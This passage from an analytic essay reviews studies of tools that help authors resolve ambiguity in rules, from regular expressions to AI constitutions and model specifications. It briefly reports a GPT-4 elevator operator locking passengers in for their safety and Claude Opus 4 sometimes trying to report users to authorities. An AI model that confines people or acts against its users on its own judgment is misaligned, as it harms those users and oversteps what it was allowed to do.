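Overall, 56% of the PICK results were right, compared with 43% and 44% in the earlier studies. Most of the difference came from the first problem. The comparison is also uneven, because the trained people had to write a formula themselves, while the PICK users chose from a list that contained the right one. The result is good evidence that people can choose between formulas they can't read, but not that PICK makes them better at formal logic than specialists.

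In principle, four yes-or-no answers are enough to tell nine candidates apart. PICK users had to judge a median of 14 cases, partly because one downvote isn't enough to eliminate a candidate. In these studies a candidate also needed four upvotes to win instead of the usual one, so the released version may need fewer cases. Prasad and colleagues don't report how long participants took, because Prolific can't tell when someone is doing something else. Fourteen cases would take three and a half minutes at 15 seconds each, or 28 minutes at two minutes each.

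### Whose meaning the PICK studies tested

Participants in these studies hadn't written the descriptions. For the regular-expression problems, Prasad and colleagues told them to follow the stated specification and not their own intuitive interpretation, according to the published study materials. The researchers also left out poorly worded descriptions, because they wouldn't have known how to analyze the results. So the studies tested whether people can apply a fairly clear description, whereas a policy author has to say what an unclear one was supposed to mean.

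Real authors might do better or worse than these participants. They know more about the rule's purpose and, unlike the students who tested APEL, can decide a doubtful point instead of guessing. But an author who has had one reading in mind for years may judge every case by it without checking the details.

The control group had to read formulas. Many policy authors would never do that, and a tool would more likely show them two readings in plain English. The PICK studies therefore did not test whether judging Dana's case works better than answering "Must the recipient always be a relative?" Researchers could test this by adding a group that chooses between paraphrases.

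### TiCoder with people

Fakhoury and colleagues had 15 programmers, some from Microsoft and some PhD students, look for a correct program among five suggestions from a language model. Four of the five had bugs. Each programmer did three tasks, with a different assistant for each:

- The basic assistant showed all five programs at once.
- The pass/fail assistant first showed two tests, each with an input and a proposed output, and the programmer said whether each test should pass.
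- The output assistant showed the same two inputs, and the programmer supplied the outputs.

The last two removed programs that conflicted with the programmer's answers. Someone who answered correctly then had three or four programs left to check.

| | Basic | Pass/fail | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks judged correctly | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Cognitive load (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
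| Average time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |

Only the pass/fail assistant significantly improved correctness. Both assistants with tests significantly reduced the cognitive load that the programmers reported on questions from a standard NASA questionnaire. The differences in time weren't significant.

These numbers are small. The design called for equal use of each assistant, but the published averages fit 15 uses of the basic assistant, 13 of the pass/fail assistant and 17 of the output assistant, which would make the scores 6 of 15, 11 of 13 and 11 of 17. What reduced the load is also unclear, because the questions both shortened the list of programs and gave people tests they could reuse. Fakhoury and colleagues mention both explanations.

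As in the PICK studies, the researchers had fixed the meaning beforehand, and participants could ask about the instructions until they understood the task. In one task, the term "increasing contiguous subsequence" confused several people. Those with the basic assistant struggled to explain what they didn't understand until they came up with an example, while those who had seen tests could point to one and ask about it. Fakhoury and colleagues observed this but didn't measure it. It suggests that cases can help people put a doubt into words, which an author has to do before settling it.

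### TiCoder with simulated users

Fakhoury and colleagues also ran TiCoder on two sets of programming tasks with seven language models. They used a correct reference program to simulate the user, so every answer was right. With GPT-4-32k on one of the sets, the top suggestion was right for 67.1% of tasks before any questions, 81.6% after one pass/fail answer and 83.7% after five. They report an average gain of about 46 percentage points within five answers when the simulated user supplied outputs, but the results in their table give an average gain of about 34.

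In the simulation, asking for an output always worked better than asking for a pass/fail answer. The human participants did better with pass/fail questions, partly because they made mistakes working out the outputs of unusual cases. The human sample is too small to settle which is better, but a company that relied on simulations alone could easily choose the type of question that its authors find harder to answer correctly.

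### Repairing conflicts with SLEEC-LLM

The rules in the study by Kleijwegt and colleagues are closer to company policy. These SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules set out how a robot or other system should behave. In one example, a care robot must call emergency services within two minutes when a user falls, but another rule forbids the call if the emergency level is low. An existing checker finds the conflict and reports it as a sequence of events and time steps. SLEEC-LLM uses a language model to turn that report into a plain description of the situation and suggest two possible repairs.

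Two small groups of experts, including lawyers and ethicists, had 25 minutes to fix conflicts that the researchers had planted in two sets of rules:

| Rules | With SLEEC-LLM | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Care robot | 4 of 4 fixed in 12.5 minutes | 2 of 4 fixed, time ran out |
| Forest-monitoring drone | 4 of 4 fixed in 25 minutes | 2 of 4 fixed, time ran out |

Each group used the tool on one set and then worked on the other without it. Tiredness could therefore explain some of the difference, although practice should have made the second task easier. With only two groups, a difference in their abilities could also have affected the result.

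The experts succeeded when the checker found no more conflicts. But removing either of the two rules about falls would achieve that, and a care home might want only one of the results. The study therefore shows that plain descriptions may help people without technical training repair a set of rules, but it doesn't measure whether the repaired rules match what those people meant. The experts also had no doubts of their own to settle, because the researchers had created the conflicts.

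### DELTA: measuring uniform application

DELTA measures how much people disagree when they apply a rule to a set of cases. For each case, every rater answers two questions: does the rule permit this, and does the rule prohibit it? The answers give each rater a score *x*:

- 1 if the rule permits the case and doesn't prohibit it
- 0 if it prohibits the case and doesn't permit it
- 0.5 if the rater answers both questions the same way, for example because the rule does neither

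The raters' average score for the case is x̄, and the disagreement is

**d = 4 × x̄ × (1 − x̄)**

This is 0 when all raters say "permitted" or all say "prohibited", and 1 when x̄ is 0.5. The rule's DELTA score is the average of *d* over all cases.

Suppose four employees apply the original sharing rule to three cases:

| Case | Answers | x̄ | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's colleague, with her consent | two "permitted", two "prohibited" | 0.5 | 1 |
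| Dana's brother, with her consent | four "permitted" | 1 | 0 |
| Dana's former stepfather, in an emergency and without her consent | three "permitted", one "neither" | 0.875 | 0.44 |

The DELTA score is (1 + 0 + 0.44) / 3, or 0.48. If the company rewrites the rule to make clear that consent is enough, everyone should permit the first case, which would lower the score to 0.15. The remaining disagreement is about whether a former stepfather is a relative, which the new grouping doesn't address.

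The score depends heavily on which cases are used. Without the case of Dana's colleague, the score would be 0.22 both before and after the revision, as if the new wording had made no difference. DELTA scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same cases and a similar group of raters.

DELTA also counts a rule's silence as ambiguity. If all four employees agreed that the rule neither permits nor prohibits something, each would score 0.5 and the disagreement score would be 1, the highest possible value. The formula splits exactly into the uncertainty of individual raters and the differences between them, so a company that left a question open on purpose should look at the two parts separately. In this example, the whole score would come from individual uncertainty.

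### How well DELTA works

Recruiting raters is expensive, so Dong and colleagues also built a version with simulated raters. GPT-5 invents the cases and describes people with opposing interests, such as a university administrator and a student activist. Gemini 2.5 Flash then answers as each person.

To test this version, Dong and colleagues wrote 20 university speech policies, ranging from a ban on threats of violence to "The university affirms its commitment to truth." The cases were 20 real campus controversies. For each policy, 30 US adults, split equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents, gave verdicts. The simulated raters ranked the policies in a similar order to the human ones, with a correlation of 0.48, where 1 means the same order. Dong and colleagues call this moderate, and they tested only campus speech policies. The result may be enough for a rough comparison of drafts,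 but not to show that a company's employees will agree about a new rule.

Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked much less well. Dong and colleagues also wrote 20 policies about a referendum on whether Australia should become a republic. Ten sounded vague but led to agreement among the simulated raters, and ten sounded precise but divided them. DELTA separated the two groups, while the direct ratings put them in nearly the reverse order. They had designed the policies to expose this weakness, so the result doesn't show how often direct ratings would fail on ordinary rules, but it does show why an author shouldn't rely on whether a rule sounds clear.

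The validation compares simulated raters with human ones but doesn't test whether a high score predicts real disputes. Dong and colleagues leave that to future work. They also didn't question an author and compare scores before and after.

A company could make that comparison on a small scale. It would randomly give half of the employees the old wording and half the new, then have them all judge the same cases. Dong and colleagues found that ten cases and ten simulated raters produced much the same ranking of speech policies as the full 20 cases and 30 raters (a correlation of 0.87). The company should also compare the employees' verdicts with the author's, because a rule that everyone misreads in the same way gets a perfect DELTA score.

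### Fuller rules on Reddit

O'Herlihy and Català studied 37,286 moderation decisions from AskReddit, a large Reddit community whose moderators have refined their rules for more than a decade. Its rules come in three levels of detail. For each level, a language model checked whether the rules supported a decision to remove or approve a post, and whether they could also have supported the opposite:

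| Rule text | Decisions where the opposite was also possible |
|---|---|
| Titles only | 18.2% |
| Titles with short descriptions and examples | 8.8% |
| Full text with exceptions and worked examples | 7.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the short descriptions. They lowered the share for removals from 32.0% to 10.2%, and the full text did not reduce it further. An author with limited time might therefore start with a sentence of explanation and an example for each rule.

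This is encouraging for revising rules, but the experiment didn't test questioning, because the moderators had already written all three versions and nobody asked them to choose between readings. The experiment also compares full rules with bare titles such as "No questions seeking professional advice", which leave out far more than an ordinary draft. And one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged every decision, so the results don't show that human moderators would disagree less. A rule can also remain unclear to people when its formal translations agree. This happened with VERIMED's rewritten rule about an "incorrect" concentration, which an engineer still couldn't apply.

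### Does the question discover a meaning or create one?

When the sharing rule's author says that Dana's colleague can have her number, they may have meant this all along or decided it only when they read the question.

Sometimes an author hasn't decided what a rule should cover before the tool asks. Prasad and colleagues give the example of a developer who asks for a pattern that recognizes the countries of North America. The developer may have no opinion about whether it includes the Caribbean until a case comes up. Prasad and colleagues describe human intent as "often elastic", which is one reason PICK doesn't try to find the mathematically best question.

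Judging cases can also change the standard an author applies. Someone who at first thinks consent is always enough might see a case about medical records, decide that some information needs more protection, and then feel less sure about the phone number.

The form of a question can influence the answer too. One of the TiCoder tasks was to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the right answer is 0. Everyone accepted 0 when the test proposed it, but when people had to supply the number themselves, half wrote 0 and half wrote 3. Some of those who accepted 0 might well have written 3 without a suggested answer. In another task, however, both proposed outputs were wrong, and everyone who used the pass/fail assistant rejected them.

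An author with the authority to decide can settle a rule either way, but the difference has consequences:

| | The author meant it all along | The author decides now |
|---|---|---|
| What the revision is | A clarification | A change to the rule |
| Past refusals to share with colleagues | May have been mistakes | May have been reasonable under the old rule |
| Who should approve it | The author may be enough | People affected by the change may need a say |
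| How stable the answer is | Probably fairly stable | May depend on which case came first |

A tool could ask, "Had you already decided this when you wrote the rule?" Memory is unreliable on this point, because once people have an answer, it can seem obvious that they always held it. But a reply such as "I never thought about that" is worth recording with the case. Emails, drafts and decisions that predate the question are better evidence of what the author originally meant.

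### Asking again later

A company can test how stable the answers are by repeating the questions after, say, a month. The new questions should test the same differences with other people and details. Instead of Dana's colleague and her phone number, the author could get this one:

> Sam has agreed that the assistant may give his address to his landlord, who is not a relative. There is no emergency. May the assistant give her the address?

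The questions should come in a different order, and the author shouldn't see their earlier answers. It also helps to include some cases that come out the same under every reading, to check whether the author is paying attention.

Even an author with a settled view will sometimes answer the same question differently. If 10% of answers are accidental mistakes, two yes-or-no answers based on the same view will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Guesses would match 50% of the time. A match rate of 66% would fit an author who had settled views on half the questions and guessed on the rest. The company would need dozens of repeated questions to tell these cases apart, so it makes sense to test a whole handbook at once.

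Changed answers should be checked before anyone calls them mistakes. If the author allows sharing a phone number with a colleague but not an address with a landlord, the rule may need a condition for the kind of information. If the author answers the original case differently when it is repeated unchanged, they may have misread it or changed their mind.

Matching answers are harder to interpret. The author may have held the same view before the first question, or may have made a decision in response to it and still remember that decision a month later. Repeating the question can show that the answer lasts, but it can't distinguish between these two explanations.

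Showing people the same cases in different orders can reveal whether the questions shape the answers. A company could give the sharing rule to 40 people who write similar rules and ask each of them to decide what it should require. Half would see a case about medical records before the case of Dana's colleague, and the other half would see the colleague's case first. If 16 of the 20 people who saw the colleague's case first would share the number, but only 9 of the 20 who saw the medical records first would, the order has probably influenced their answers. Memory can't explain that difference, because each person answers only once. These people would be deciding what the rule should say, not recalling what its author meant, so the test measures how easily questions can shape a decision. If the effect is large, the tool should show the author both cases before recording an answer to either.

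## Rules for AI behaviour: open-ended words and several authors

AI companies also write rules for how their models should behave. Some call the document a constitution and others a model specification. The sharing rule could appear in one, but most of the rules around it would be harder to formalize:

| | Typical access rule | Typical constitution or model specification |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "Teaching assistant", "submitted" | "Harmful", "ethical" |
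| Conflicts between rules | A fixed order decides | Someone has to judge which principle matters more |
| Authors | One administrator | Several departments, sometimes members of the public |
| Interpreter | A program that always gives the same answer | A language model, whose answers can vary |

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example based on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which rank preventing harm to humans above obeying orders. GPT-4, playing an elevator operator under these laws, had heard that a deadly virus had put the city in lockdown. When a couple insisted on going to the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the elevator for their safety. It later released them, reasoning that longer confinement would do more harm than good. The ranking is easy to formalize, but it didn't determine what GPT-4 should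 do, because that depended on what counted as harm.

A misreading can also be harder to correct. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model criticizes responses using a randomly chosen principle and revises them. A model also judges which of two responses follows a principle better. Developers then train the final model on the results, so how the principles were read influences the final model's behaviour. An administrator can edit an access rule in a minute, but a company that discovers a misreading after training may have to train the model again.

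### Two rules and two questions

He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023. The document is old, so the two rules below are examples of the type and may not match Anthropic's current rules. One is:

> Your response must discourage and oppose torture, slavery, cruelty, and inhuman or degrading treatment.

"Cruelty" and "degrading" are vague, but the structure formalizes well. Taking torture as the example, a tool could use three variables: whether the conversation mentions torture, whether the response opposes it, and whether the response promotes it. Two plausible readings are:

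- **Speak out:** IF mentions THEN opposes
- **Don't endorse:** NOT promotes

A solver would find that the readings differ when a conversation mentions torture and the response neither opposes nor promotes it. The tool could then ask:

> A history student asks which methods of torture the Inquisition used. The assistant describes them accurately, without condemning or defending them. Is this response acceptable?

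If the answer is yes, the rule means "don't endorse", and if it is no, the rule means "speak out". Either answer would also settle many similar cases about slavery or cruelty.

The other rule is "Your response must minimize long-term risks for humanity." Every translation of it might contain the same single variable, "minimizes risk", and a solver would find no disagreement, as with "emergency" in the sharing rule. The tool would have to get its cases elsewhere, for example from a language model. One could be:

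> A user asks for help faking the safety results of a drug trial. The assistant refuses. Should it also report the user to the authorities?

He et al. suggest that a model could take a principle about long-term risk as a reason to act against individual users. They mention Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users for serious wrongdoing, though they say it's difficult to establish a causal link between such a principle and this behaviour. An answer to this question from the principle's author would be valuable, but it would settle little beyond reporting. For instance, it wouldn't settle whether the assistant should teach a student how viruses become resistant to vaccines.

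### How differently models read the same rule

When a solver can't compare two readings, a tool can have several interpreters judge the same cases and look for disagreement. He and colleagues did this with five language models, which judged whether responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each of the 56 rules. They measured disagreement by applying the formula for semantic entropy to the models' verdicts instead of to groups of formulas.

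For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one judge disagreed in more than 85% of them.

These figures probably overstate the disagreement about what the principles mean. One dissenting judge is enough for a conversation to count as a disagreement, and all five judges were fairly small models that are now old. Anthropic wrote the principles for choosing between two responses, for example by picking the one that "most supports and encourages freedom". He and colleagues turned them into requirements that a single response must meet, which may also have made them harder to apply. Judges with the same views about humanity could easily disagree about whether a response that corrects a spreadsheet formula indicates a desire solely for humanity's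 benefit. The author could settle many such cases by saying whether a response complies when the rule has nothing to do with it.

Disagreement can also come from how principles are combined. Suppose a constitution requires a model to be correct, brief and polite. One response is correct but long and curt, and another is brief and polite but contains an error. The second response wins a majority vote of the principles because it satisfies two of the three, but a judge who puts correctness first would choose the first response. The constitution supports both choices because it has no rule for combining its principles.

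In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They used constitutions that language models had extracted from people's choices between pairs of chatbot responses, and predicted further choices in several ways. Two of these were giving the whole constitution to a model as judge and taking a majority vote of the separate principles. They agreed on 73.4% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips.

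The models also disagreed about individual principles. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which response it favored about 72% of the time. The same model agreed with itself in repeated runs 80.5% of the time. Much of the disagreement between models could therefore come from variation that also occurs within a single model, which asking an author would not necessarily remove.

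People didn't write these constitutions, so the 73% doesn't measure how clearly a company's own authors write. But a written list of principles has the same gap if it doesn't say how to combine them. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tests model specifications more directly, using over 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values. Scenarios where the twelve models disagreed strongly had 5 to 13 times the usual rate of specification violations. The paper recommends clarifying the specification where disagreement is high, and those scenarios would also be natural ones to ask the specification's authors about.

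### What automatic refinement decides for the author

He and colleagues tried to reduce disagreement by having a language model rewrite the rules. To simulate different readers, they gave one judge model twelve interpretive strategies adapted from legal practice, such as following the text narrowly or reading it broadly in light of its purpose. They then looked for wording that led the judge to the same verdict under all twelve.

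One of their two methods trained the rewriting model with this reward:

**reward = (1 − β) × (1 − average entropy) + β × (1 − edit distance)**

The first part rewards agreement, and the second, weighted by β, rewards staying close to the original text, as measured by edit distance. But edit distance counts changed characters, which is a poor guide to meaning. For example, adding "not" to a rule changes very few characters but reverses what the rule requires.

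The best revisions reduced entropy sharply on 5,000 conversations that the researchers had kept aside for testing:

| Original requirement (shortened) | Revised requirement (shortened) | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture | Not promote or condone torture | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy | Not infringe upon anyone's privacy | 0.345 | 0.096 |
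| Respect freedom of thought | Not contain content that violates freedom of thought | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first three revisions turn a duty to do something into a ban on doing the opposite. This probably makes judges agree because most ordinary responses obviously comply with the ban. But in the torture rule, the revision replaces the speak-out reading with the don't-endorse reading, and the author would have to choose between those two readings when answering the question about the Inquisition. He and colleagues discuss this rule as an example of changed meaning, although their discussion swaps the original and revised versions. Most of the seven people who checked the selected revisions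 saw no substantial change, but they hadn't written the constitution, so they couldn't say which version its authors wanted.

The last two revisions have a different problem. A response about a spreadsheet doesn't literally "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks", and the low entropy doesn't show whether the twelve simulated readers agreed that such a response fails or passes.

The twelve readers were also the same model with different instructions, so the result doesn't show that different models would agree about the new wording. Clifford and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that they would. Their refinement method raised agreement between the model judge and majority vote from 73.4% to 78.4%, but agreement between different models on which response a principle favored rose only from about 72% to 73%.

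More detailed instructions can produce agreement on wrong answers. In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a panel of models judged which requirements an automatic checker could decide. Adding a decision procedure and worked examples to the models' instructions reduced the share of contested requirements in the EU's AI Act by 30.9 percentage points. But the newly agreed answers were right only 57.7% of the time, while calling all of those requirements checkable would have been right 74.6% of the time. With eight different but equally correct worked examples, accuracy was 75.9%. The additional instructions didn't help with rules for AI agents.

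Consulting the authors would let the tool refine a rule to match what they meant, rather than only to make models agree on how to apply it. The authors could say whether the assistant must speak out against torture, and the tool could reject any wording that contradicted their answer, however consistently models applied it. He et al. point out that courts can consult the history of a law, while Constitutional AI has no comparable record of why its rules say what they do. A file of cases the authors had judged, with their reasons, would provide one.

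Authors could also choose how a model should read a rule. In another experiment, He and colleagues kept the wording and told all five judge models to use the same interpretive strategy. For the five rules they tested, the judges disagreed most, or nearly most, when given no strategy. The best strategy depended on the rule, and for some rules only a few strategies reduced disagreement. Without a strategy, the judges generally read rules broadly, which an author might not expect. A tool could therefore show the author a case in which the narrow and broad readings differ and store the author's choice as an instruction to the model.

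### Has anyone asked the authors?

There appears to be no published study in which a tool asked the people who wrote an AI company's constitution or model specification which of several competing readings they meant. Companies may well do something similar internally.

The closest published example concerns definitions for labelling harmful content. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) describe a system at Cisco, the networking company where they work. Models from different companies apply the same definition to real conversations. When their labels differ, an AI system traces the difference to a section of the definition and drafts a correction. A person accepts, changes or rejects the correction, and the models then label the conversations again.

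The team had earlier found contradictions between its public description of harassment, its reviewers' workbook and the instructions in its software. The three texts differed, for example, on whether criticizing a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment. The team debated these points and recorded its decisions. This is close to asking authors to choose between readings, except that the alternatives came from existing documents.

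The resulting definitions are long, and the one for harassment has over 300 lines. With one-paragraph definitions, pairs of models disagreed on 2 to 66 of every 1,000 conversations, depending on the models and the category. With the long definitions, frontier models disagreed on fewer than 3. Three models also agreed more often than three people who used the same document:

| Category | Cases per 1,000 without unanimity: people | Cases per 1,000 without unanimity: models |
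|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

This is good evidence that detailed definitions can make models more consistent. It is weaker evidence that the definitions capture what people meant, because a reviewer who sees one drafted correction might accept it without thinking of another. The definitions are also for labelling conversations, which is a narrower task than deciding how an assistant should behave in them.

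*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes another method for content moderation, attributed to Dave Wilner. A model judges each case using several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case to the people responsible for the policy. A company could use this method for the torture rule without any formal logic. It would find the Inquisition case only if such a conversation came up and the paraphrases happened to produce different verdicts, whereas a solver could construct the case in advance.

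### When the authors disagree

A constitution may have a dozen authors, so the tool needs a way to determine whose answer counts. The simplest way is to name one person for each rule, such as the privacy officer for the sharing rule. This works for specialist questions, but less well for a word like "harmful", where a lawyer, a safety researcher and a product manager may all have good reasons for different answers.

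Public participation makes it harder to determine who can say what a rule means. He and colleagues describe a project in which about 1,000 American adults proposed and voted on principles for an AI system. The participants submitted more than 1,100 statements, some of which contradicted each other, and the developers rewrote the popular ones in a standard form for training. A participant could explain their own statement but couldn't speak for everyone who had voted for it. Although the developers could explain their rewritten version, it might differ from what the voters had supported.

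Majority voting doesn't fully solve the problem, because the result can depend on what the tool asks. Suppose a rule says that the assistant must refuse if the information is dangerous *and* the user is likely to misuse it. Three authors consider the same request:

| Author | Is the information dangerous? | Is misuse likely? | Should the assistant refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | yes | yes | yes |
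| Safety researcher | yes | no | no |
| Product manager | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

Each author applies the rule correctly. But if the tool asks about the two conditions, the majority answers require a refusal, while if it asks about the outcome, the majority wants the assistant to help. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox. A group should therefore decide before voting whether to count votes on the conditions or on the outcome.

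The tool should also keep each person's answer and reason. If it stores only "no, by majority", a later reader can't tell that the two people who voted no had different reasons. Until someone with authority decides the case, it shouldn't become a test that every later version of the rule must pass.

*PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that helps a group find the source of its disagreement. Members add concrete cases to a draft policy. Each case has a label showing whether the current policy allows it, disallows it or is ambiguous, and members vote separately on what *should* happen. If most members want to disallow something that the policy allows, the system suggests changing the policy. If most are unsure what should happen, it shows no alert, because members need to discuss the case before editing the policy.

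The same separation would work for the authors of AI behaviour rules:

| | Authors agree on what should happen | Authors disagree on what should happen |
|---|---|---|
| They read the text the same way | Change the text if it gives another result | Discuss the outcome, since rewording won't help |
| They read the text differently | Reword it to give the agreed result | Settle the outcome first, then reword |

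Kuo and colleagues tested PolicyCraft for three days in two university classes, where 68 students wrote rules for using AI in their coursework. Within each class, they randomly assigned students to PolicyCraft or to a basic version without the tools for cases:

| | Class 1, basic | Class 1, PolicyCraft | Class 2, basic | Class 2, PolicyCraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 22 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
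| Policies written | 31 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Policies with majority support | 7 (23%) | 14 (74%) | 7 (37%) | 8 (73%) |
| Average entropy of the votes | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

Lower entropy means more agreement. The PolicyCraft students also found it easier to understand why people agreed or disagreed. In the second class, though, the two groups wrote almost the same number of popular policies. The percentages differ mainly because the PolicyCraft group wrote fewer unpopular ones.

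Only two groups used each version, and students within a group influenced one another, so a few persuasive people could have affected the results. Unlike the basic version, PolicyCraft also included AI assistants that suggested cases and revisions, so comparing the two can't show how much the cases helped by themselves.

Students from outside the classes rated the popular policies from both versions, and their ratings showed no statistically significant difference in quality. Some thought the PolicyCraft policies made it clearer which uses of AI were acceptable, but others found them too long or difficult to apply. Discussing cases may help a group agree on rules without making those rules better for everyone else. This is a reason for a company to show its revised constitution to people who weren't in the discussion.

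### Reasons to leave a word open

An open word can cover situations that its authors didn't foresee. A list of harmful requests written before AI agents could send emails would probably miss some of the harm those agents can do, but the word "harmful" still covers it. An open word also leaves room for discretion, so a model can answer a nurse's question about drug doses differently from a teenager's. And it can help people compromise, because those who agree on a general aim can sign a document without first settling every case.

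Some early evidence suggests that broad principles can work. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes an experiment in which the developers of Constitutional AI compared detailed constitutions with a single principle, roughly that the AI should do what is good for humanity. The model with the single principle behaved quite well and detected harmfulness better than a model trained on human ratings. But the models are now old, and good behaviour overall doesn't show that a model will give consistent answers in difficult cases.

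Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a language model can settle the meaning of an open-ended term too early, by choosing one of several legitimate meanings and skipping the debate people would normally have about it. They call this "ambiguity collapse". In one of their examples, an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts" and used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue. The Bible is a borderline case, but a yes-or-no answer hides this from the people who have to decide.

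Gur-Arieh and colleagues also object to how He and colleagues treat disagreement. They think that when judges disagree about what benefits humanity, the rule raises a moral question on which reasonable people differ, and rewriting it until the judges agree would only hide that question. Unanimous judges would worry them too, because agreement between models can make a contested choice look like the only correct one.

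This objection is convincing for a word like "harmful", though some of the disagreement in He and colleagues' experiment may come from conversations where the rule hardly applies. It is much weaker for the grouping in the sharing rule, since authors rarely leave a rule's structure ambiguous on purpose. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also argue mainly on conceptual grounds and don't measure how often the harms occur. A tool that asks authors avoids part of the problem because people make the choice, but it can still push them to settle the meaning of a word they had good reason to leave open.

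Some evidence counts against the argument from compromise. Dong and colleagues used DELTA, their measure of how much people disagree when they apply a rule, to test whether ambiguous statements attract broader support. They analyzed four online consultations, one on ride-hailing in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria. Participants in each consultation formed two opinion groups, and the researchers scored every statement by its support in whichever group supported it less. A statement with 80% support in one group and 30% in the other scored 0.3. More ambiguous statements did not score reliably higher in any of the consultations.

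Dong and colleagues also studied statements that an AI system had written to help divided groups in the UK find common ground. When the statements were more ambiguous, fewer people strongly agreed, and more people slightly agreed or were neutral. The share who disagreed changed little. Ambiguity seems to have made supporters less enthusiastic without winning over opponents.

These results are correlations, and the ambiguity scores came from simulated raters that the researchers hadn't checked against human raters on these topics. Members of the public voting on short statements may also behave differently from a dozen colleagues who have to agree on a document. The results still weaken the assumption that vague wording will help people agree, but they don't affect the arguments from new situations and discretion.

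### "Leave this open, and say who decides"

When a tool shows authors a case, it can let them reply "Leave this open, and say who decides." Kiro lets authors dismiss the question as intentional ambiguity, but that doesn't settle who will handle the case when it happens.

There are several possible answers to "who decides", and the choice depends on the stakes:

| Who decides | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
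|---|---|---|
| The model | Frequent cases where little is at stake | Different models and runs may disagree |
| The user | The choice affects mainly the user | It doesn't protect other people |
| The business using the model | Standards differ between workplaces | Users may get different treatment without knowing why |
| A named person or committee | Rare cases with serious consequences | The assistant has to do something while it waits |

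Because of the last drawback, the reply also needs a temporary instruction. For the sharing rule, the record could be:

> "Emergency" includes any immediate threat to life or health. Whether it includes anything else is deliberately left open for the privacy officer to decide. Until she decides, the assistant does not share the user's details, but it may offer to pass a message to the user. The company will review this after six months.

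If Dana's brother then says she has lost her passport abroad and asks for her hotel's address, the assistant has an instruction to follow. The privacy officer can decide this case without defining every emergency. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe how some judges similarly settle only the dispute in front of them to keep the larger question open.

Once the authors have left a word open, the tool should stop asking about it and exclude it from automatic refinement. Otherwise, in the next round, the tool would find the disagreement again and rewrite the rule until the disagreement disappeared. The tool should still check that every model follows the temporary instruction, because the authors have decided that part.

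Authors could overuse this reply to avoid difficult decisions. A company can watch for this by counting the cases that reach each decider. If the privacy officer has ruled on 30 lost passports and always given the same answer, the authors can add that answer to the rule and leave the rest of "emergency" open.
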